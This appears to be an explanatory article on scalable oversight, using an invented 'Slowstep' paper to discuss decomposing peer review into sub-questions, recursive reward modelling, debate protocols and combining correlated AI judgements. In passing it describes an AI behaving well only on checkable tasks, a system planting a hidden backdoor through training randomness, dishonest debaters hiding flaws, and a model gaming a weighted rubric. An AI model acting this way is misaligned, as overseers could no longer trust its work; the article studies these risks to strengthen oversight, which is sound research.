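# Splitting the evaluation of specialist work into smaller questions that non-experts can check with AI help

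## How a judgement about a paper is split into smaller questions

Decomposition means splitting one judgement into narrower questions whose answers together settle it. A conference deciding whether to publish a research paper can ask separately whether the proofs are correct, whether the authors ran their experiments properly, and whether the results are new. AI safety researchers became interested in decomposition because they need people to judge the work of AI systems, often in fields those people do not know. In their version, AI systems do much of the checking. The narrower questions are called sub-questions, and an AI system that answers one of them or points out flaws is called a helper. The non-expert judge is the person who gives the verdict but lacks the knowledge to do or fully check the work alone.

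### Training on human judgements

Developers train many AI systems on people's opinions of their output. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a system's answers are good. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the developers then adjust the first system until its answers get high predicted ratings. This process measures approval rather than truth, and the two match only when people can tell good work from bad. If a rater cannot spot the gap in a faulty proof, that proof scores as high as a sound one, and if faulty proofs are easier to write, training will produce more of them.

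In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues argue that the problem arises because such training relies on human supervision, which they expect to fail for models that surpass people. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, showed the problem as a graph in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Human feedback starts to fail once AI can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

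Scalable oversight uses AI to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. Leike's standard example is a large program written by a language model. Few people would find a subtle bug in it, but many could confirm one if a helper pointed to the line and gave an input that makes the program fail. The person still needs some knowledge of the subject. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Filan about a preliminary experiment in which people who could not program tried to find problems in code with an AI assistant, and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". Decomposition partly addresses this difficulty because it can supply the questions in advance.

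### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed judging research papers this way in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Their "academic researcher task" is to train an AI system to carry out a series of experiments and write a paper about them. To grade the papers, they suggest training another system as a reviewer. It checks whether the first system performed the experiments correctly, and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results.

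Leike and colleagues also give the example of a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel to give it one grade is slow and expensive, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the spelling, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing the book because it deals with one aspect and requires writing far less text, and they note that most educated people could do it. For the research paper, they cite peer review, in which reviewers routinely assess research with much less work than it took to produce. But peer reviewers are specialists, so their speed doesn't show whether a non-expert with helpers can judge a paper at all.

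The helpers need training too. In recursive reward modelling, people first train a system on a task simple enough for them to judge unaided. In each later round, they train a new system on a harder task, and the previous round's system helps them judge the new system's output. The helper might summarise a large amount of data, supply background, or solve a sub-problem that the person gives it. Its task must be simpler and narrower than that of the system under evaluation. People and helpers divide up only the judging, so the system that writes the paper may write it in one go.

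Leike's talk sorts tasks into levels by how much help people need to evaluate them. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone. At level two they need a helper trained only on level-one tasks, at level three they need a helper from level two, and so on. The number of levels can grow quickly. Leike agreed with an audience member that if the only way to demonstrate a bug is a complicated test program, the person needs another helper to look for mistakes in that program.

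Leike had no method for telling which level a task is on. The AI system may have a better idea of this than its supervisors, and could behave well only on tasks they can check. The 2018 paper also leaves open whether errors accumulate. Small mistakes by early helpers might cause larger ones in the systems they help to train, or developers might be able to reduce them, for instance by training systems to look for such mistakes.

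### Whether judging is easier than producing

All of this assumes that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", as Leike and colleagues put it. Evaluation can be easier because it takes less labour or fewer insights, and they compare the assumption to a well-known conjecture in complexity theory.

Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* makes the fullest case for the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning. Buyers compare smartphones that they could not build, and employers assess their staff in a fraction of the time the job takes. Leike argues that the same is true of research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes upwards of 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while its four reviewers spend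 a total of about 12 hours on it. Two committees reviewing the same paper still agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time, though they could both be wrong. Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* roughly estimates the gap between evaluating and producing work in another setting. The workers who helped to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, were better at evaluating answers than at writing them, and the difference was equivalent to using about 100 to 1,000 times as much computation in a model's initial training.

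Research is harder for non-experts to judge than these everyday examples, however. Anyone can read a football scoreboard or hold a phone before buying it, but a false theorem looks much like a true one. A non-expert reading a paper is closer to someone buying nutritional supplements, which the essay gives as a counterexample. Buyers cannot measure what is in a pill without laboratory equipment, and the market fills up with products that lack what their labels promise.

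In reply to a question at the 2023 talk, Leike gave two further exceptions: encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that the reverse is true of signatures made with a secret key, which are very hard to produce without the key but which everyone can verify. So a proof of who wrote something can be hard or easy to check, depending on its form. This is encouraging for decomposition, which works by changing the form of a question.

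Two cases in the essay are more worrying because they resemble reviewing work by an untrustworthy AI system. The first is input built to deceive, which is harder to judge than honest input. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden behaviour in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code. The second is code that might be too dangerous to run, where finding a hidden flaw could take more work than rewriting the code from scratch.

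Yes-or-no questions are another exception to the assumption in the 2018 paper, and they matter more here than ciphers do. To check the answer "yes, the theorem is true", a person has to work out whether the theorem is true, which was the original task. Leike and colleagues argue that checking becomes easier again if the person also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. Whether to publish a paper is a yes-or-no question, as are most of its sub-questions. A helper that answers only yes or no is therefore of little use to a non-expert judge. It also has to give the line of the proof, the row of the table or the earlier paper on which its answer depends.

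### Five types of sub-question

Conferences already partly divide the judgement. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers about quality, clarity, significance and originality. These headings suit specialists, but an outsider can't tell whether a submission is "technically sound", just as they can't tell whether to publish it. Even specialists reviewing theory papers "are not expected to verify every line". Dividing the questions into five types shows more clearly what help each one needs.

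| Type | What it asks | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do the conclusions follow from the theorems and results? | Mostly evidence; opinion on how far a result generalises |
| Proofs | Is every step of the mathematics correct? | A machine, if someone has written a formal proof; otherwise evidence, in the form of argument |
| Experimental protocol | Did the authors run the experiments and comparisons properly? | Evidence: code, data, records, a fresh run |
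| Novelty | Has anyone published this before, and does the difference matter? | Evidence for the first half, opinion for the second |
| Formatting and reporting | Does the paper follow the rules and report what it should? | Mostly a machine |

A program can answer some questions without anyone having to use judgement. For example, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, because the proof is written in a language that allows this. Other questions can be settled by evidence, which means that people who look at the same facts ought to agree. The rest are matters of opinion, on which well-informed people can look at all the facts and still differ.

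Formatting is the easiest part to check. Under the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, a paper may have up to nine pages of content, must use a prescribed style file and must be anonymous, and the conference may reject it without review if it breaks these rules. Checking what a paper reports is nearly as mechanical, but it is easy to mistake for checking whether the work is correct. On the NeurIPS checklist, authors themselves report whether they have stated all the assumptions behind their theorems and included complete proofs, as they did on the 2022 version. A program could confirm that a proof is there, but whether the proof is right is a different type of question and needs a different helper.

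Evidence is harder to separate from opinion. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes integrity checks from judgements of scientific worth. Integrity checks look for plagiarism, invented citations or code that fails to reproduce the reported numbers. A paper needs to pass them, but one that does can still be poor. Hullman collected the signs of quality proposed in 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, and objects that many of them, including replication on new data, are contestable judgements presented as checks. A method can beat its rivals every time someone repeats the experiment because test data leaked into its training or because the rivals were set up badly, and a real improvement can fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. Repeating an experiment shows whether the result is stable, which is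 a different question from whether the method works, and a decomposition that treats the first as an answer to the second is mistaken.

### An invented paper and its tree of questions

Suppose a paper proposes Slowstep, a method for training neural networks. Training changes a network's internal settings in many small updates so as to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors. Slowstep makes an update smaller when recent updates have pulled in different directions. The paper proves a convergence theorem, which guarantees that training approaches the best attainable result. After T updates,

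f(x̄) − f* ≤ C/√T

where f is the loss, x̄ the average of the settings over those updates, f* the lowest possible loss and C a constant. Four times as many updates halve the bound. The paper then reports three benchmark experiments, on image classification, translation and speech recognition, in which Slowstep beats a standard method each time.

The question at the top of the tree is whether a conference should publish this paper. Part of what lies beneath it looks like this:

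- Validity: do the conclusions follow?
  - Does the theorem cover the networks in the experiments?
    - What kind of loss does the theorem assume, and do these networks have that kind?
  - Does the abstract claim more than three benchmarks can support?
    - Which sentence makes the broadest claim, and which result backs it?
- Proofs: is the proof of the theorem correct?
  - Does the theorem follow from the paper's three lemmas (intermediate results)?
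  - Is each lemma correct?
    - In the second lemma, may the authors replace the average of a product by the product of the averages?
      - Does the same batch of data affect both quantities?
- Experimental protocol: was the comparison fair?
  - Did the authors tune the standard method as carefully as Slowstep?
    - How many settings did they try for each?
  - Is the gain larger than chance variation?
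    - How often did they repeat each run, and how far apart were the results?
- Novelty: is the method new?
  - Has anyone published the same rule for shrinking updates?
    - Do these two formulas, side by side, give the same update?
  - Does the difference from earlier work matter?
- Formatting and reporting: does the paper follow the rules?
  - Does the main text fit in nine pages?
  - Does every cited paper exist?

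The branch under the second lemma goes deepest, and it illustrates what a helper can do for a judge who doesn't know the mathematics. The lemma replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, but these are not always equal. For example, let X be 1 if a fair coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, and let Y equal X. Each averages zero, so the product of the averages is zero, but X times Y is always 1. The replacement is valid if the two quantities are independent. In the lemma they are the size and direction of an update, so the judge only needs to check the paper's description of the method to see whether the current batch of data affects both. If it does, the step needs a justification that is missing from the paper.

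Other branches never reach a question that a non-expert can check. For example, "does the difference from earlier work matter?" can't be settled by answering simpler questions. A helper can find the earlier papers and set out the arguments, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### Three conditions for a correct verdict

The judge can reach the right verdict on Slowstep only if the helpers answer correctly. If one of them misses that an older paper contains the same formula, the judge will mistake an old method for a new one.

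The smaller questions must also cover everything important. Leike and colleagues ask for an exhaustive decomposition because training can push any ungraded aspect in an undesirable direction. Without the question about tuning, a paper's method could come out ahead in all three comparisons just because the standard method was run badly.

The answers must also combine into the right verdict. A combination rule turns the answers to the sub-questions into one decision. Suppose the helpers correctly report that the experiments are sound, the conclusions about them follow, the method is new, the theorem's proof has a gap in its second lemma, and the text is half a page over the limit. A rule that follows the majority of answers would accept the paper with its theorem unproven. A rule that rejects for any fault would reject the paper even if the extra half page were its only fault. A sensible editor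 might tell the authors to shorten the text and either repair or remove the theorem.

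## When dividing a question preserves the right answer

The judge in the Slowstep paper cannot check every answer the helpers give. Researchers have tried to prove how much a person has to check to catch a false one, using tools from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the computing time or memory they require.

### Proposals, objections and replies

Leike and colleagues write the simplest kind of judging as a formula in logic:

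∃x φ(x)

This means "there is an x that passes the check φ". An AI system supplies x, such as a finished piece of work, and a person carries out the check. One example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, where "quick" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

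Some work is too hard to check even when it is finished. The next formula brings in an assistant:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

It means "there is an x such that, for every y, the check passes". Here y is whatever the assistant contributes. For example, if x is the proof of Slowstep's convergence theorem, y could be an objection to it. No objection to a good proof succeeds, so if the assistant always finds the best objection, the person can judge whether that objection succeeds instead of judging the whole proof.

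Objections can mislead too, so another level adds a reply. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the choice of a holiday. One AI system, Alice, recommends Alaska. Another, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A person who stopped listening after Alice's objection would rule out Bali because of a problem that Bob can solve.

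Irving and colleagues define debate as a game in which two AI systems take turns making statements and a judge picks the winner. To study it mathematically, they replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Each extra turn adds a quantifier ("there is" or "for every") to the formula for whether the first debater can win.

| Turns | Formula | What the judge sees | Problems covered |
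|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H | The question alone | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(x) | A proposed answer | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(x, y) | An answer and an objection | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(x, y, z, …) | A whole debate | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is one example. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. But the result shows that a limited judge could in theory reward correct answers to questions much harder than those it could answer or check alone.

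### Decomposition trees and their cost

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) define exactly what it means to divide a question. They replace a yes-or-no question x with q sub-questions. A one-step aggregator is a simple program that takes x, the sub-questions and a yes-or-no answer to each, then either rejects the division as invalid or returns an answer to x. Whenever it accepts a division, correct answers to the sub-questions must produce the correct answer to x. Everyone involved agrees on the aggregator before the debate starts.

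One common aggregator returns "yes" only if every sub-answer is "yes". This suits checking a proof, since one false step leaves the theorem unproven. Another aggregator returns the majority sub-answer. Li and colleagues use the majority aggregator for a claim that a judge would believe if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported it.

Dividing the sub-questions again, and then their sub-questions, produces a decomposition tree. At the bottom are the leaves, each of which is a single question for a person. With q sub-questions at each step and d levels, the tree has

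q^d leaves.

If each question splits into five, four levels of splitting give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 leaves. If each splits into ten, six levels give a million. Any step-by-step check can become a deep tree if its record is divided into halves, then quarters, and so on down to single steps. Twenty levels of halving cover a little over a million steps.

### Following the disputed branch

In a debate, the judge doesn't have to answer all these leaves. Alice answers every sub-question, Bob picks an answer he thinks is false, and Alice then has to divide that sub-question. In the tree with 625 leaves, Bob makes four choices and the judge answers one leaf.

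Irving and colleagues explain this with the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The upper half contains only two, so Bob disputes that count. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the second count. She divides it into one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last count, and Alice has to name a prime in that range. She names 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

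Alice can choose where to put the extra prime, but she cannot get rid of it, because her numbers have to add up. For about a million numbers, Bob would need only twenty choices, and the judge would do some addition and then check one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how often a judge has to consult the record of a debate. It proves that, for every problem that debates of polynomial length can decide, this count need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

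But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where this holds. In their own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But finding a revealing pixel in a small image is much easier than finding a gap in a long proof.

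### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the PSPACE theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false branch. Real debaters have limits. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates they held between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

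Their simplest illustration also concerns primes. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. A computer can run this test quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but the test does not reveal any factors.

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime anyway. A number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 93 here. So Alice divides her claim into three parts: 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 31, none from 32 to 61, and none from 62 to 92. If all three were true, the number would be prime. Bob knows from the test that at least one is false, but not which one. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97, he can win only by guessing the last range, and then guessing correctly again when Alice divides it.

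With a number this small, Bob could try all 91 candidates. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits that no known method can factor in a feasible time. Alice doesn't know the factors either, and she can build the argument without knowing where its error is.

Alice can use the same tactic against Bob's argument, which depends on a proof that the primality test works, by saying that this proof must contain an error somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's is wrong. Checking a few steps at random is unlikely to show which argument is wrong, because almost all of Alice's steps are right, as are all of Bob's.

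Barnes and Christiano think a judge could still tell these two arguments apart, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a short proof. They saw no such difference in the physics debates. There, a debater could start from any answer, true or false, and look for a related claim that was probably true if the answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it was wrong. The debater asserted this claim, said it supported the answer, and then defended it in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either was defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

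A judge also can't identify a dishonest argument by its length. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments as trees of questions, and each tree had about 30 questions with less than half of its branches expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a question at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

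They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. This is a serious restriction for judging research, because experts are often right to be 90% confident of something even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A specialist who has seen many similar proofs fail might distrust Slowstep's proof without being able to point to the step that fails.

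### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into sub-questions, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers.
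3. Alice picks a sub-question whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that sub-question in turn.
4. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. In the example of 8,633, Bob can say that each range has a one-third chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't reliably show that any of these estimates is badly wrong. If she hides one false claim among five, Bob gives each a one-fifth chance of being false. When she picks a true claim, his estimate is off by only a fifth, and if she does the same in the next round, by only a twenty-fifth.

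But Bob can also use low probabilities against an honest argument. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. Suppose each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A step is ρ-stable if the answer to the larger question then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If all five sub-answers have to be right, ρ is 5, because making one of them wrong at random gives each a one-fifth chance of error but always makes the larger answer wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the majority decides, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

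They then prove two results. In the first, Alice knows the correct answer to every sub-question and has a stable way of dividing the question. If she is honest, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. The second covers a dishonest Alice and does not require stability. For any strategy she adopts, some strategy for Bob holds her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

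where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Apart from η, an Alice who gives the right answer to 60% of questions can earn at most 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. So if training finds these strategies, it should push her towards correct answers.

These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to settle on his best response to whatever she does. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Bob's computation also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-questions per step. This factor is about 33,000 for five sub-questions and a billion for ten. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in how an earlier one defined stability.

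The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Alice loses if she can defend a true claim only through an unstable division, because the judge cannot tell her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest mathematical proofs as the likely example, since a proof depends on every step. They propose requiring formal proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

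### Sampling the steps that matter

Li and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice divides the question and answers each sub-question. Bob then calculates how easily errors in her sub-answers could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a sub-question at random, with more important ones more likely to be chosen, and the debate continues there. After d rounds, a person checks only the final sub-question.

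Bob can challenge Alice's argument without knowing which of her answers is false. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of those at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she lied about. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one false report could reverse the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive to a single false report.

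The general proof uses the same reasoning. Bob gives each sub-question a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ, the same number as in the definition of stability. If her conclusion is false, her false sub-answers form such a set. Bob therefore picks one of them with a chance of at least 1/ρ at each level, and he catches her by the end of the debate with a chance of at least

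1/ρ^d.

Repeating the debate raises this chance. How much checking Bob saves depends on the aggregator, as these results for trees with four levels show:

| Aggregator at each step | ρ | Leaves in the whole tree | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 sub-answers must be "yes" | 5 | 625 | At least 1 in 625 |
| Majority of 5, and Alice says all 5 are "yes" | 5/3 | 625 | At least 1 in 8 |
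| Majority of 99, and Alice says two-thirds are "yes" | About 4 | 96,059,601 | At least about 1 in 256 |

When every sub-answer has to be right, random sampling is no better than picking one of the 625 leaves blindly. It greatly reduces the checking needed when only a majority has to be right.

The guarantee holds for each question, whatever Alice does. An honest Alice always wins if she can divide the question without exceeding the permitted sensitivity and can answer every sub-question correctly. Each debater does best by following the protocol honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier than with prover-estimator debate.

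They also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs the person to answer at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With five sub-answers that must all be right (ρ = 5) and four levels (d = 4), that is at least 563 of the 625 leaves. This minimum holds even if an honest Bob sees the whole tree and helps the person. The obfuscated arguments problem therefore remains for long proofs that have no formal version.

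### Whether hard questions can always be divided

These protocols work only if a decomposition tree exists. In AI safety, the factored cognition hypothesis is the idea that hard questions can always be divided into ones that people can answer. Abram Demski argued in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debate might work without this assumption, and Rohin Shah disputed this in the discussion that followed.

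Shah distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, a person can either answer any question directly or divide it and combine the answers correctly. According to Shah, iterated amplification needs this version because people divide the questions and AI systems answer the parts. Recursive reward modelling is a related method, although Leike and colleagues hope that one AI system could propose how to divide an evaluation and another could point out what that division omits.

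Under the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a person could recognise each leaf and each combining step as correct, even if they could not find the tree themselves. Shah argued that debate requires only that this version is true and that the debaters are capable enough to find the tree.

Demski instead assumed that if a proposal or an argument is bad, somebody can explain why to a person. In Demski's game, the judge assesses each statement as it is made. A debater gains one point for a convincing rebuttal and loses two if the opponent then rebuts it. A debater who concedes loses no more points, so one who has run out of honest replies does better to concede than to invent a reply.

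Shah objected that this fails if even honest arguments have convincing rebuttals, because the players and the judge could then not tell honesty from dishonesty. Demski conceded that the scoring rule helped only under strange assumptions, under which debate seemed bound to fail anyway, but he hoped that misleading rebuttals would be harder to find than honest ones. Shah had also tried to show that Demski's assumption implies the weak hypothesis, by arranging each proposal and its rebuttals into a tree. Demski replied that exposing bad arguments does not guarantee that every correct answer has a good argument supporting it, and Shah withdrew the claim.

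So Demski's case for debate without the hypothesis still holds, but the benefit is smaller. The judge in Demski's game has to assess each claim on its merits, and the debate protects the judge from misleading arguments. Debate would stop a judge from accepting a bad objection to Slowstep, but a judge who cannot follow the second lemma at all still needs someone to divide it.

### The judge in the theorems

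The theorems also simplify the human judge. The later ones treat the judge as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question, and they define the correct answer at each leaf as whatever the oracle returns. A person who believes that the average of a product always equals the product of the averages would approve the faulty step in Slowstep's second lemma, and that approval would be correct by this definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic human errors among the problems their protocol leaves open. Li and colleagues also need people to recognise whether a proposed division is valid, which may take more expertise than answering a leaf.

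People can also judge an argument by how it sounds. Demski imagines someone who asks an AI system for the shortest route between several cities and approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. The program H can easily check a route, but this person gets it wrong after a single statement.

The proof that no protocol can do much better also depends on the oracle, because it assumes that debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted system convinces a limited checker, can achieve much more when the checker can use a computation's internal structure. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgement, since someone would essentially have to read the code that produces that judgement.

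Finally, the judge needs access to the facts in dispute. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. For the same reason, a debate about whether the Slowstep paper tuned the standard method fairly requires the records of its runs.

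## Combining the answers into a verdict

Even if every answer about the Slowstep paper is correct, the verdict can still be wrong if the combination rule is bad, a question is missing, or several answers depend on a false assumption. In practice, some answers will also be wrong, and the combination rule determines how much they affect the verdict.

### Rules for combining answers

The strictest rule rejects a paper if any check fails. Suppose there are five checks, one for each type of sub-question, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound papers, independently of the others. A sound paper passes all five with probability

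0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

So the rule produces a false reject (it turns away a sound paper) almost a quarter of the time. Now take a paper with one flaw, which the relevant check misses 5% of the time. A false accept happens only if that check misses the flaw and the other four raise no false alarm:

0.05 × 0.95^4 ≈ 0.04

A weighted sum instead gives a paper points for each check it passes and accepts the paper if its total reaches a pass mark. If the five checks count equally, a pass mark of 80% allows one failure and a pass mark of 60% allows two.

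| Rule | Sound paper passes | Paper with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checks, reject if any fails | 77% | 4% |
| 5 checks, equal weights, pass mark 80% | 98% | 82% |
| 5 checks, equal weights, pass mark 60% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 25 checks, reject if any fails | 28% | 1.5% |

Unequal weights can fix this when there are few questions. If formatting is worth 4 points, the other four types are worth 24 each, and the pass mark is 80, a paper with bad formatting passes with 96 and a paper with a faulty proof fails with 76. But if the 24 points for proofs are divided among 24 steps, a paper with one false step loses only one point and passes with 99, even though its theorem is unproven.

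The strict rule, by contrast, rejects most sound papers when there are 25 checks, unless each check wrongly flags only about 1% of them. Having a second helper confirm each flag before it counts also reduces false rejections. If the second helper is as reliable as the first and errs independently, then with five checks the rule passes 99% of sound papers, but also about 10% of papers with one flaw.

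The judge can also read all the answers and decide freely. This lets the judge respond sensibly to an extra half page or a gap in a lemma. But the judge then has to know how much the gap matters to the rest of the paper, which is part of the specialist knowledge that decomposition was supposed to replace.

### What training does to a weighted sum

The choice of rule matters more when developers train an AI system on the verdicts, because the system can learn to exploit the rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions. Another model scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria with a separate score for each. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria the same and changed only how they combined the scores.

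They then had a different model grade the results using physician-written criteria that were not part of the training. These criteria test whether an answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Rule used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
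| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 |

The model trained on the weighted sum improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of detailed rubric used in its training. But when a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When answers had to meet all the criteria in a group to earn points, naming an item without discussing it earned nothing.

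Better rules recovered only about a third of the loss, and a system can still make up for one failed group by passing others. A rule that works for a final verdict can also be too coarse for training. When the researchers reworded the criteria and merged them all into a single group, the results on the physicians' criteria were equally good (36.9), but in about two-thirds of cases all the model's answers to a question got the same reward, which left it little to learn from.

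The effect also depends on the subject. In science, changing the rule without rewording the criteria recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. In writing, the weighted sum improved the corresponding score. All the judges here were AI models, so the good result for a single overall score doesn't show that human non-experts would combine the answers equally well.

### Helpers that make the same mistakes

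The percentages for the five checks assume that errors are independent. Suppose three helpers answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the judge follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

which is 2.8%. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third helpers add nothing.

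Real models are closer to the bad case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave the same questions to nine models from seven developers. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the main test φ was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

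When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since each of the three most correlated pairs contained models from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. With one exception, methods that reweight the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. The exception was unstable, doing better than that on one test but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

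In the main test, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. But Kohli also got about two effective votes on a test with definite answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a judge who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

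This may get worse as AI helpers improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Shared errors also matter when each helper has a different question. Suppose a paper has one flaw in its proof and another in its experiments, and the judge rejects the paper if either check finds a flaw. The paper passes about 0.2% of the time if the checks are independent, but about 4% of the time if they always miss their flaws together. Both checks could miss if one model does them and misunderstands how Slowstep chooses the size of an update.

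### Questions that nobody asked

A conference that doesn't ask whether authors tuned the standard method fairly will accept some unfair comparisons. If 5% of submissions have this fault, it will go unchallenged in about 5% of the papers considered, and leaving out the question does little by itself to change that share. But if the question is missing when an AI system is trained to write papers, the system gains from tuning the standard method badly, so the fault can become more common until nearly every paper has it.

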